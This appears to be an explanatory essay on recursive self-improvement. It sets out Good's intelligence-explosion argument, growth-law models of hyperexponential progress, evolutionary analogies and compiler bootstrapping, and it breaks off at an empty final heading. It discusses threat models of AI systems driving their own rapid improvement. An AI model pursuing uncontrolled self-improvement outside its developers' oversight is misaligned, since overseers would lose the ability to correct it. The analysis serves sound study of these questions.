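# Bootstrapping: programs that design better programs, and whether progress becomes hyperexponential

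## What bootstrapping means and how fast it could make progress

Bootstrapping means using a tool to build a better tool of the same kind, then using that better tool to build the next one. In computing, the tool may be a program or a machine that runs programs. *AGI* (McAllester, 2020), a set of lecture slides, lists two things under bootstrapping: the steps by which programmers went from binary machine code to Fortran compilers, and a 1960s forecast that machines would one day design their own successors. In AI, the usual term is recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps to improve itself or build its successor, and the successor then does the same. Such loops attract attention because the gains might compound. If every new tool makes the next one easier to build, progress could speed up, perhaps past any fixed rate of growth.

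Suppose a program A repairs faults in other programs, and takes 60 minutes to repair a test set of a hundred faulty ones. A is given its own text and writes ten altered copies of itself. A selector, meaning whatever decides which variant stays, runs the copies on the same hundred programs, rejects any copy that leaves a fault behind, and times the rest. The fastest takes 54 minutes, so it replaces A and the process starts again. A round is one pass from an existing tool to a better one in use, and the round time is the calendar time that pass takes.

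The evaluator that selects between versions matters as much as the program. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines a self-improving system as one that helps to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, where an evaluator determines what "better" means. In the example, "better" means faster on a hundred particular programs, so a copy that had only memorised the repairs for those programs would win.

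Bootstrapping doesn't require the program to work alone. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) applies the term recursive self-improvement to everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, including loops whose gains soon stop. An engineering team that uses this year's model to write the training code for next year's is bootstrapping, even though no program has modified its own code. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop does require improvements from one cycle to add to the capacity for further improvement, so using more AI at work is not enough.

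### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The classic case for expecting dramatic results comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and declined to guess what principles those designs would use.

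Good's premises deliver only one better machine. As Ord points out, an explosion requires the process to repeat, which Good left implicit. Even repetition doesn't guarantee an explosion. If every round cuts the earlier repair program's repair time by 10%, the program finishes in under a minute after 39 rounds. If instead the first round saves 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, halving each time, the program improves in every round forever but never gets below 48 minutes. Each program builds a better one in both cases, so knowing that a better designer can improve itself doesn't tell us by how much or how quickly.

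Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the size of the gain as the open problem. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", the claim that among systems of a certain class, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. In an intelligence "fizzle", each further step of performance requires exponentially more computing, so an AI that invests an amount of work w in itself gets back something like log(w). Reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)), which is hardly more, and the series soon stalls. In "combustion", returns are slightly above break-even, much as they have been in the world economy, and growth stays roughly exponential. In an "explosion", returns are far above break-even.

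His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reactor reached k = 1.0006, where k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron's fissions lead to, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The count rose that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given k = 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky rightly disclaims any argument by analogy from uranium to minds, but the arithmetic is useful because it shows that the same gain per step can produce a controlled experiment or a disaster, depending on the delay between steps.

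The argument continues. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) was written by a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. As *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises their case, AI that drives its own progress could compress years of advances into months. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see ordinary tools, closer to the switch from machine code to modern programming languages. Both sides agree that AI helps to build AI, but they disagree about whether the help grows from one generation to the next, and whether it grows by enough for progress to grow faster than any exponential.

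### Better output, better code, better process

People use "self-improvement" for at least three different things, and evidence for one of them often gets passed off as evidence for another.

A program can improve its output without changing itself. The repair program might check its own repairs and fix a mistake. Those repairs get better, but the program will be no better at making the next ones.

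A program can also improve its own code, as in the example, where a faster copy replaces the original. That gain lasts, but it may not help the program in the next round of self-improvement, because fixing faults in other people's code and writing good variants of itself are separate skills.

The program can also change the process that makes the improvements, including how it picks which parts of its text to alter, how many variants it tries, and how it learns from failures. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) orders recent AI work in a similar way, from artefacts that evolve under a fixed loop, to agents that modify themselves, to changes in the procedure that generates future modifications. This last sense is the original meaning of recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Yudkowsky's writings of the 2000s, where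 it meant improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not only its performance on tasks.

The distinction is older than its use in AI. Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer, applied it to organisations. *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ* lays out his scheme, in which an organisation's "A" activity is its ordinary work, such as building mousetraps. "B" is any effort to do that work better, and "C" is any effort to get better at B. On this account, most organisations already do all three, but C tends to be weak and haphazard. Engelbart's strategy was to invest in C first so that the gains would improve B and A as well.

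Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, define the "improver" as whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. They stress that a more capable agent need not be a better improver, because an agent's current score can differ from how productive its descendants turn out to be. The fair test is to start from one system, give the old and revised improvers equal budgets, and see which gets further. In such a test, a system called MetaRSI-v1 gained 7.2 points in its second term of improvement with the revised improver and 4.9 with the old one. Over five terms, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The gain per term declined in both cases, so improving the improver increased the total gain in this case but did not make progress accelerate.

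Results of this kind are also rare. Chen and colleagues find that nearly all the papers they surveyed study what they call bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator and tends to converge. Very few study systems that also rewrite their own standard of improvement.

### The kinds of growth

"By how much, and how quickly" becomes easier to handle as an equation. Let A stand for a capability level, some measured quantity such as the efficiency of a piece of software. The standard model of feedback makes the speed of improvement depend on the level already reached:

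dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the rate at which A grows, and k is a constant that sets the pace (unrelated to Fermi's k). The growth exponent p determines how strongly current capability speeds up further gains, so that doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^p. If p = 0, capability has no effect on the rate, so A grows linearly.

When p is between 0 and 1, improvement speeds up as A rises, but less than proportionally, so the percentage growth rate falls. Progress accelerates but eventually grows more slowly than any exponential. At p = 1 the percentage growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential and the doubling time is fixed. Above 1 the percentage growth rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. At p = 2, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes five years,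 the next takes two and a half, then one and a quarter, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to only ten years.

It is tempting to conclude that anything faster than exponential must end in a singularity. Ord shows that this is an accident of the formula. His counterexample, with a constant k added, is

dA/dt = kA ln A

Here the percentage rate is k ln A. It rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, which is what hyperexponential growth means. But the rate rises slowly enough as A grows that A remains finite at every date. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A is a double exponential. Ord suggests that such a law might arise if A is the number of AI researchers at work and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another's results.

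In this numerical comparison, every curve starts at A = 2.72 (the number e, which keeps the arithmetic simple), growing at 10% a year with continuous compounding.

| Growth law | Start | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2, slower than exponential | 2.72 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 10.9 |
| p = 1, exponential | 2.72 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 20 |
| kA ln A, double exponential | 2.72 | 5.2 | 11.7 | 15.2 | about 1,600 |
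| p = 2, singularity | 2.72 | 5.4 | 27 | infinite | – |

By year nine, the exponential is still growing at 10% a year, the double exponential at about 25%, and the p = 2 curve at 100%. At year five, though, the double exponential and the p = 2 curve are less than 5% apart, even though the p = 2 curve will reach infinity in five years and the double exponential never will. Measurements of AI capability are nowhere near precise enough to distinguish the two. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of the growth law, returns over a limited period can neither confirm a coming singularity nor rule one out. Even growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, which would be hyperexponential if the pattern continued, would not lead to a singularity.

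Whether progress counts as hyperexponential also depends on how we measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but Elo is the logarithm of an underlying playing strength, so their strength has grown roughly exponentially. Similarly, if we measure ln A instead of A in the table, the double exponential becomes a plain exponential. The p = 2 curve still reaches infinity in year ten, so this change of scale does not remove the singularity.

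Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Li and colleagues note that Chan's group reads it as the point where the model breaks down. The best-known precedent is a model of human population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of almost exactly the p = 2 kind to 24 estimates of world population spanning two millennia, and it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and the fit had an error of five and a half years either way. The fit itself was serious. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, finds that the formula matched actual population until the 1990s, which means it kept working for about three decades after 1960 but failed well before the date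 it gave for infinity. Anyone who argues for p above 1 in AI is likewise making a claim about only part of the curve, and has to say where that part might end.

In the economic model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth becomes explosive only if the feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to new ideas. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but real loops run in rounds. Ord proves that if rounds cannot shrink below some minimum length, no gain per round is large enough to produce a singularity.

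### Four questions for any loop

Few real loops come with a measured p. Four plainer questions do much of the same work, and they apply to an evolving species as well as to a software company:

1. What does the loop improve: an output, the tool itself, or the process that makes the improvements?
2. What selects the changes that stay? It might be a test, a proof, a benchmark, a human being or survival.
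3. How long does a round take?
4. Does the gain per round grow or shrink?

Improvements can come faster even while each comparable one takes more labour than the last, if more people and machines join the work and share what they find. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) uses "recursive gain" for a different case, in which a system helps to build a successor for which the next improvement of similar size takes less work, or the same resources produce a bigger one. It counts a sequence of systems as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue along it.

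## Biological evolution as the model for accelerating progress

Biological evolution is the oldest loop of this kind. Organisms vary, survival and reproduction select among the variants, and the next generation starts from the survivors. Over roughly four billion years, this process has led from single cells to humans, who write software.

People who expect AI progress to accelerate often take evolution as their model. They point out that, along with traits such as claws and eyes, evolution produced mechanisms that changed how later adaptation happened. Sex brings together useful mutations that arose in different parents. Gene regulation, the system of switches that turns genes on and off, lets one small mutation resize a whole limb. Nervous systems let an animal adjust within its own lifetime, and culture lets it pass on what it has learned. They argue that each mechanism sped up later adaptation,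 so the history of life accelerated, and that software should accelerate too because a program that improves the making of programs is the same sort of mechanism.

Biologists agree that the mechanisms exist, but it is much less clear that together they have accelerated evolution over the whole history of life, or that the same would happen with software.

### How evolution gets better at evolving

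Evolvability is a lineage's capacity to produce variation that selection can use. Richard Dawkins made the case for the idea in 1988 with a program that drew "biomorphs", branching stick figures whose shapes depended on a handful of numerical genes. He bred them by picking the figure he liked best from each litter. After he changed the drawing rules to allow mirror symmetry and repeated segments, the same procedure produced insect-like forms he had not been able to reach before. He suggested that rare changes of this kind had also occurred in nature, such as the first segmented body, and that the lineages that acquired them went on to diversify.

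Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg made the idea more exact in 1996, drawing partly on experience with computers. Random changes to an ordinary program nearly always break it, so mutation and selection fail to improve it. Whether they can succeed depends on how changes in the code affect the program's behaviour. In an organism, it depends on how changes in the genes affect the body, and Wagner and Altenberg argued that modularity makes improvement easier. If most genes affect only one functional group of traits, a mutation can improve the jaw without harming the kidney.

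Showing that natural selection favours evolvability is harder. Selection favours whatever helps an organism now, but a better capacity to adapt helps only its descendants. Andreas Wagner (2022), not the Wagner of the 1996 paper, could still point to little experimental evidence on the question.

*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) describes an experiment with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can mutate between two forms. One overproduces cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of the liquid, where there is oxygen. The other makes no cellulose and does well once a mat exists. The researchers set up four populations of eight lineages each and required every lineage to mutate repeatedly from one form to the other and back. At each switch, they picked a single colony of the required form to found the next culture. If a lineage had not produced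 one in time, it went extinct and was replaced by a copy of a surviving lineage. Selection within a flask therefore favoured cells in the required form, while selection between lineages favoured those that were good at producing the other form next time.

Over three years, the winning lineages in two of the four populations lost genes for repairing DNA, which raised the mutation rate throughout the genome by a factor of 300 to 350. A third population suffered a mass extinction at the 48th switch, and the fourth evolved something more precise than a genome-wide increase in mutation.

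Most of its switches came to depend on one regulatory gene, which contains the seven-letter sequence GGTGCCC followed by another GGTG. When a cell copies its DNA, the two strands sometimes separate and rejoin one repeat out of place, and the copy gains an extra GGTGCCC. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so seven extra letters garble everything after them and disable the gene, which turns the cell into the cellulose-making form. Losing the seven letters restores the gene and turns the cell back. The extra copy also gives the strands more places to slip. With two copies, slips in this gene were several hundred times as frequent as in the ancestor, and with six copies more than 10,000 times as frequent, while the mutation rate across the whole genome stayed the same. As these mutations spread, the share of lineages that died at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

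This is a real case of a loop improving the process that makes the improvements. But it depended on the same two challenges recurring, so that adapting to past challenges also prepared lineages for future ones. It also depended on successful lineages replacing failed ones, without which all four populations would have died out early. A selector that always keeps the program with the best current score applies only the within-flask kind of selection. Some designers of self-rewriting coding agents therefore keep an archive of older versions, whose descendants may turn out better.

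### The major transitions

In their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed the largest changes in how evolution works. The list runs from replicating molecules enclosed in compartments, through chromosomes, the genetic code, cells with nuclei, sex and multicellular bodies, to animal colonies and human language. In many of these transitions, units that had reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, as did the bacteria that became the mitochondria in our cells. Several also changed how organisms store or transmit information. Language, for example, lets a useful discovery spread in an afternoon rather than over generations.

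The transitions seem to crowd towards the present, though this may be partly because anyone listing the steps that led to their own species tends to notice more of the recent ones. Prokaryotes, the simple cells without nuclei that include bacteria, existed by about 3.5 billion years ago. Cells with nuclei appeared about 2 billion years ago, animals perhaps 1.25 billion years ago, and language within the last few million years at most.

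We can't tell from the gaps how hard the steps were, either. Yudkowsky gives an example that builds on work by the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, some of which take ten hours on average and others a hundred. Nearly everyone fails. The few who succeed will have spent about as long on the ten-hour locks as on the hundred-hour ones, because only people who were very lucky with the hardest locks finish. Similarly, if observers arise only on planets where every improbable step happened in time, they should expect those steps to be spaced roughly evenly in their past, however much the steps differ in difficulty. Showing that progress accelerated requires a quantity to measure.

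### Fitting curves to genomes

Sharov (2006), in *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, proposed measuring an organism's complexity by the size of its functional, non-redundant genome, which excludes DNA that has no function or duplicates other DNA. Total genome size is a poor guide, since some single-celled organisms have more DNA than any animal studied. Sharov had three reasons to expect positive feedback, with larger genomes growing faster. New genes usually start as copies or recombinations of old ones, so a larger genome supplies more raw material. A gene that makes copying more accurate protects all the others, including genes that evolve later. And a more complex organism offers more ways for a new gene to be useful.

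He used five data points: prokaryotes at 0.5 million DNA letters, cells with nuclei at 2.9 million, worms at 73 million, fish at 133 million and mammals at 480 million. On a logarithmic scale they lie close to a straight line (R² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit), which corresponds to exponential growth (p = 1). The growth rate is 7.8-fold per billion years, or a doubling every 340 million years.

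Sharov's five points are weak evidence. When he varied the two oldest within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 4.6-fold to 15.3-fold per billion years. Between neighbouring points it ranges from about 3-fold to about 30-fold, with no steady trend. His curve also describes only the most successful groups, which were picked in hindsight. He left out plants partly because their functional genomes had grown more slowly than those of vertebrates. The largest known bacterial genome would imply growth of only 2.5-fold per billion years.

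Sharov extended the line backwards to a genome of almost nothing about 10 billion years ago, long before the Earth formed, and concluded that life might have arrived from elsewhere. The journal printed its reviewers' objections with the paper. Eugene Koonin pointed out that prokaryotes were the only organisms on Earth for the first 1.5 to 2 billion years of life, and that there is no evidence that their maximum genome size grew during that time. He saw an early burst of growth, a long standstill and another burst when cells with nuclei appeared. Chris Adami, whose definition of complexity Sharov had borrowed, called the paper "an example of how not to analyze data". He compared it to using the straight-line fall in his own marathon times to predict when he would break the world record.

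Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014), in *Earth before life*, found a more technical fault. Random errors in the dates flatten a fitted line, which makes growth look slower than it was and pushes the estimated origin of life too far back. Correcting for a typical dating error of 500 million years raises the estimated growth rate to about tenfold per billion years and widens the margin of error enough to allow for life having started on Earth. Juckett (2026), in *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends*, later extended similar lines for seven features, including genome size and number of genes, and arrived at an origin 8.6 billion years ago. He calls the analysis speculative and lists this kind of steady growth among its assumptions.

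The claim that growth was faster than exponential comes from *Relationship between Genome Size and Organismal Complexity* (Markov, Anisimov and Korotayev, 2019; first published in Russian in 2010). The paper compares nine groups of organisms, each nested inside the one before, using the smallest genome known in a living species from each group and excluding parasites that live inside cells. The last column of the table gives the doubling time that would account for the increase in genome size from the previous group.

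| Group | Smallest genome (million letters) | Appeared (million years ago) | Doubling time since previous group (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All life | 1.3 | 4,000 | – |
| Cells with nuclei | 9.2 | 2,000 | 710 |
| Animals | 19.6 | 1,250 | 690 |
| Chordates (vertebrates and close relatives) | 68.6 | 575 | 370 |
| Vertebrates | 342 | 540 | 15 |
| Four-limbed vertebrates | 931 | 375 | 110 |
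| Amniotes (reptiles, birds and mammals) | 951 | 315 | 2,000 |
| Mammals | 1,695 | 220 | 110 |
| Primates | 2,215 | 65 | 400 |

An exponential curve fits these data with an R² of 0.914. A "biexponential" curve, which is a double exponential like Ord's counterexample, has one more adjustable parameter and reaches 0.979.

Markov and colleagues offer a mechanism in which each of N genes has two parts, and a new gene forms when copies of parts from two different genes join. The number of possible new genes is then 2(N² − N), or about 2N². If new genes appear in proportion to the number of possible ones, then dN/dt = kN², which is the p = 2 law. Plain duplication gives p = 1, and they suggest that a mixture of the two gives something in between. The weak point is the assumption of proportionality, because most possible combinations are useless and the derivation doesn't show that the number of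 useful ones grows as N². The same problem applies to a library of software components, where every addition creates more combinations to try and also more failures to weed out.

In the table, doubling times shorten until vertebrates appear, and the genome then grows fivefold in 35 million years. Markov and colleagues attribute this jump mainly to two duplications of the entire genome. Growth looks hyperexponential from the origin of life to the first vertebrates, but it slows after that. Their fitted curve implies that the genome should now be doubling about every 100 million years, but the last step in the data, from mammals to primates, is four times slower than that.

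Skladnev, Klykov and Kurakov (2013), in *Complication of Animal Genomes in the Course of the Evolution Slowed Down*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the same nine points. The curve grows exponentially until the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms a little over 500 million years ago, and slows after it. Their fit is also excellent (R² = 0.972), but they divided history into four phases and adjusted the growth constants between them, which would improve the fit of almost any curve. Both laws can fit because nine points, half of them in the last tenth of the timeline, are not enough to distinguish between them.

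Markov and colleagues themselves date the end of the acceleration to the early or middle Mesozoic, the age of the dinosaurs. They argue that complexity kept growing by other means. Humans and a millimetre-long worm each have roughly 20,000 genes, but about 94% of human genes can each yield several different proteins, compared with about 15% of the worm's. Larger brains came later, followed by speech and writing. This account is plausible and probably matches how most people picture the acceleration of life. But if we switch to a new measure each time growth in the old one levels off, almost any history will look like unbroken acceleration.

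### Evolution in flasks and in computers

In experiments that track evolution directly, it slows down over time. The longest-running one is Richard Lenski's, which began in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, all from a single ancestral strain. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh medium with enough glucose for about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes a sample of each population. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants. They measure fitness as the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestor's.

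Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves in 2013 using 50,000 generations of data. In one, fitness approaches a ceiling. The other is a power law, in which it rises more and more slowly but has no ceiling. The power law fitted better. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give it as

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. They then tested it with more than 1,100 new competitions, using nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the curve with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3% and the power law 3.9%. The bacteria gained 5.1%.

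So improvement continued a little faster than expected, but it had become very slow. By the formula, fitness reaches 1.5 times the ancestor's after about 14,000 generations and twice the ancestor's after about 286,000. In terms of dA/dt = kA^p, this is a growth exponent of about −9.5, which means the bacteria improve more slowly as they become fitter.

Lenski and colleagues point to two causes. A beneficial mutation tends to help less in a bacterium that is already fit. These bacteria also reproduce asexually, so useful mutations in different cells can't combine. Instead, the lineages compete, and the loser's mutation is lost. Some populations evolved much higher mutation rates and improved faster, as the model predicted. The higher rates made these populations better at improving, but as in the MetaRSI-v1 test, this raised the total gain without making progress accelerate. Current fitness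 was also a poor predictor of long-run success. Akst reports in *Evolvability, observed* that the most successful strains in the experiment were those with the greatest potential for further adaptation.

The best defence of the accelerating view is that the bacteria in Lenski's flasks face the same problem every day, while organisms in nature don't. One of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the medium all along for other reasons, and this new resource put it on a different path from the rest. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes another experiment, in which Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano grew *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in still and shaken flasks. The bacteria quickly diversified in the still flasks, where conditions varied from place to place, but not in the shaken ones.

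Researchers can test this with digital life, since they can give it any environment they like. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray started with one program 80 instructions long. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared that used their neighbours' copying code, then hosts that resisted them, then programs that exploited the parasites. But after such a burst, runs tend to settle into variations on what has already appeared.

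Avida, a successor from the early 1990s, lets researchers reward programs with extra processor time for performing logic operations. In a 2003 experiment by Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues, 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest of nine rewarded operations. When the researchers rewarded only the hardest operation, no population evolved it. The easier operations had served as stepping stones, which the researchers had to supply. Once a population can perform all nine, it has few rewards left to gain.

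Sharov cites other work with digital organisms in which genomes grew in information-rich environments and shrank in information-poor ones. The runs were too short to reveal accelerating feedback, as he acknowledges. In *How Evolution Got So Good At Evolving*, Cowing (2025) reports that University of Michigan researchers found that evolvability can itself evolve in simulated populations. But no digital system has yet kept producing major novelties at a rising rate.

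### Human brains and the size of the search

Yudkowsky argues from human ancestry that improving a mind need not get much harder as the mind gets better. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early upright-walking relative, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to get to modern humans. If each step in cognition had needed far more evolution than the last, the second interval should have been much longer. Brain size also grew at a steady or slightly rising rate. And if returns had diminished steeply, other species would have nearly caught up, but chimpanzees fell further behind.

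He considers the objection that selection on brains may have become much more intense once hominids competed mainly by thinking, which would hide diminishing returns. He grants that selection probably did intensify and that this alone could explain the slight speed-up, but he thinks it can't hide a steep decline in returns. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through a population. If later mutations had brought only tiny benefits, almost none would have spread, and brains would have stopped improving.

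This shows that the mutations kept improving reproductive success, but not necessarily that they produced large gains in intelligence. When people compete with one another, being slightly cleverer than the neighbours may help as much at a high level of intelligence as at a low one. Yudkowsky allows for this in the case of sexual selection, where everyone prefers the cleverest available mate. The same could apply to politics, trade or war, in which case the fossil record is weaker evidence about returns than he supposes.

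Even taken at face value, the argument covers only half of what hyperexponential growth needs. Natural selection improved hominid brains without itself improving, and Yudkowsky stresses this because he expects an AI to supply the missing feedback. He reads the hominid record as showing that steady effort yields steady gains. If so, and if effort grows in proportion to capability, growth is exponential (p = 1). Hyperexponential growth requires either that improvements become easier as capability rises or that effort grows faster than capability. Yudkowsky himself says that the hominid record doesn't require increasing returns per mutation.

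In *Self-improving AI*, AI researcher John Storrs Hall (2007) tries to answer what some in the field call the "bootstrap fallacy", the view that no machine can improve itself without limit. Every structure that a search builds adds parts that can vary, so the number of possible next steps grows. Hall argues that, by this logic, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, much as early self-improving programs stalled. Because evolution continued, he reasons that some technique must keep shrinking the search as complexity grows, and that programmers might be able to borrow it.

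Gene recombination shows what such a technique could look like. A 300-letter gene has about 10^180 possible sequences, far too many to search at random. But an organism with 20,000 two-part genes can form only about 800 million new ones by joining parts, and every part already works in an existing gene. Modularity also helps by letting selection improve one component at a time.

Hall's inference is weaker than it looks, though, because evolution nearly stalled at single-celled life. On Koonin's reading, prokaryotic genomes reached their characteristic size early and stayed there. In more than three billion years, only one lineage, or very few, got past this barrier, after an enormous number of attempts. This is some evidence that evolution has a technique for keeping the search manageable, but a poor search with a great deal of time and material could be expected to produce the same result.

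### What evolution had that software lacks

Evolution had billions of years and ran its trials in parallel. Earth has roughly 10^30 microbes at any moment, and each new one tests a slightly different design. A software project that has to train a model or run a benchmark for every trial gets far fewer. Evolution could work with mutations that nearly always fail and go two billion years with little growth in its largest genomes, but a software project can't.

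Evolution also needed no one to set its problems or test its solutions. Predators and parasites improve, climates shift, and every adaptation changes the conditions for other species, while survival tests the results. A program that improves programs needs a source of harder tasks once it has solved the old ones, as the Avida experiment shows. Competition between programs may not be enough, since the hosts and parasites in Tierra created problems for each other and still levelled off.

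Other differences favour software. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene that raises fitness by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading and, if it does, takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. An engineer who finds a 3% improvement can put it into every copy of a program the same day. Engineers can also reach designs that have no useful intermediate stage. Freely rotating wheels are efficient but very rare in nature, because a partly formed wheel doesn't help an animal.

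The largest difference may be in how long each round takes. Lenski's bacteria go through more than six generations a day, while humans need about 25 years for one, so genetic evolution's rounds became longer along the lineage that supposedly shows acceleration. Cultural change doesn't have to wait for a new generation, because an idea can spread and change many times within a single lifetime. Software can do the same, and much faster, so culture is a closer precedent for it than genetic evolution is.

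## Compilers and tools built with themselves

Programmers have built tools with earlier versions of the same tools since the 1950s, and the compiler is the best-documented case. A compiler translates programs from a language that people find convenient, such as Fortran or C, into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. Since a compiler is a program, it can translate its own source code, and programmers call this bootstrapping too. One round of this can take minutes, but by most measurements compilers improve by only a few per cent a year.

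### From machine code to self-compilation

Early programmers wrote machine code by hand. Every operation and memory location had a number, and inserting one instruction could mean renumbering much of what followed. To avoid this, they wrote an assembler in machine code. It let them use names like ADD and converted the names to numbers. The assembler made it practical to write a compiler for a high-level language, in which one line such as x = a + b replaces several instructions. Programmers could then write the next compiler in the high-level language and translate it with the existing one.

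Much of the appeal of writing a compiler in the language it compiles was that it was easy to revise. *The Compiler in LISP* (1959), an anonymous memo on an early Lisp compiler, gives easier major changes as the reason for writing it in Lisp rather than assembly language. The memo also describes a plan to have version A of the compiler translate version B.

Timothy Hart and Michael Levin carried out a similar plan at MIT around 1961, and the 1962 Lisp manual describes their compiler. They already had an interpreter, a program that runs other programs step by step without translating them first. They wrote their compiler as a Lisp function called "compile", loaded it into the interpreter, and had the interpreter apply "compile" to its own definition. The output was the compiler in machine code. According to Olsen's *The First Lisp Compiler*, Hart and Levin called it the first compiler to have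 compiled itself by running in an interpreter, though Donald Knuth's RUNCIBLE may have an equal claim. Hart and Levin's compiler replaced Robert Brayton's Lisp compiler, which was written in assembly language and was harder to maintain.

Hart and Levin expected compiled functions to run about 40 times as fast as interpreted ones, a gain Olsen attributes to the interpreter's inefficiency. If the interpreted compiler took 40 minutes to compile itself, the compiled one would take one minute. But it would produce the same machine code it was already running, so the next round would also take one minute.

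### The three-stage build

GCC, one of the most widely used C compilers, goes through this process whenever someone builds it from source code with the default settings. The build compiles the same source three times:

1. The compiler already on the machine translates GCC's source, which produces stage 1.
2. Stage 1 translates the same source, which produces stage 2.
3. Stage 2 translates the same source, which produces stage 3.

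Stages 1 and 2 usually differ because different compilers produced them. The old compiler might turn a loop into ten instructions where GCC would use six. But both stages are translations of the same source, so they should give the same output for any input. Stage 1 turns GCC's source into stage 2, so stage 2 should turn that source into an exact copy of itself, which is stage 3.

The build compares stages 2 and 3 to check this. GCC's *Makefile Targets* says that a working compiler should produce the same files "regardless of how it itself was compiled". If the two stages differ, stage 2 has probably translated GCC incorrectly, which GCC's installation manual treats as a potentially serious bug. The comparison is an unusual selector because a build passes only if further rounds would produce the same compiler as stage 2.

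A clever enough compiler may seem able to avoid this. Most compilers are optimising compilers, which rewrite a program to do the same thing faster, for example by moving a calculation out of a loop when its result never changes. An optimising compiler run on its own source might produce a better optimiser, which would then produce a better one still.

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky explained why an optimising compiler cannot keep improving by compiling itself (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). An optimising compiler must preserve a program's output for every input. A compiler's outputs are translated programs, so a compiler that optimises itself runs faster but produces the same translations as before. Its set of optimisations is fixed, and any program that improves itself by choosing from a fixed set of changes will eventually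 run out of useful ones.

Yudkowsky allows for one exception, a compiler that searches for optimisations until a time limit expires. A faster copy would get through more of the search. Suppose the first search makes the compiler 20% faster. The new copy searches 20% further in the same time and finds a 24% speed-up over the original. The next finds 24.8%, and the series approaches 25%, the solution of x = 0.2(1 + x). The series would grow without limit only if the first search at least doubled the compiler's speed and every further minute of searching were as productive as the first, which Yudkowsky calls unrealistic.

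In *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, Lopes and Regehr (2018) note that real compilers rarely have enough time to apply every transformation that would obviously help. But if GCC stopped searching for optimizations after a fixed time, its output would depend on its own speed, and stages 2 and 3 might no longer match.

GCC also has an optional build in which the compiler counts how often each part of its own code runs during a compilation, and the build then uses the counts to lay out that code better. In tests with version 3.3, this made the compiler about 7% faster on C programs, according to GCC's manual. Repeating the measurement would add little, because the same source doing the same work would produce nearly the same counts.

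### The Futamura projections

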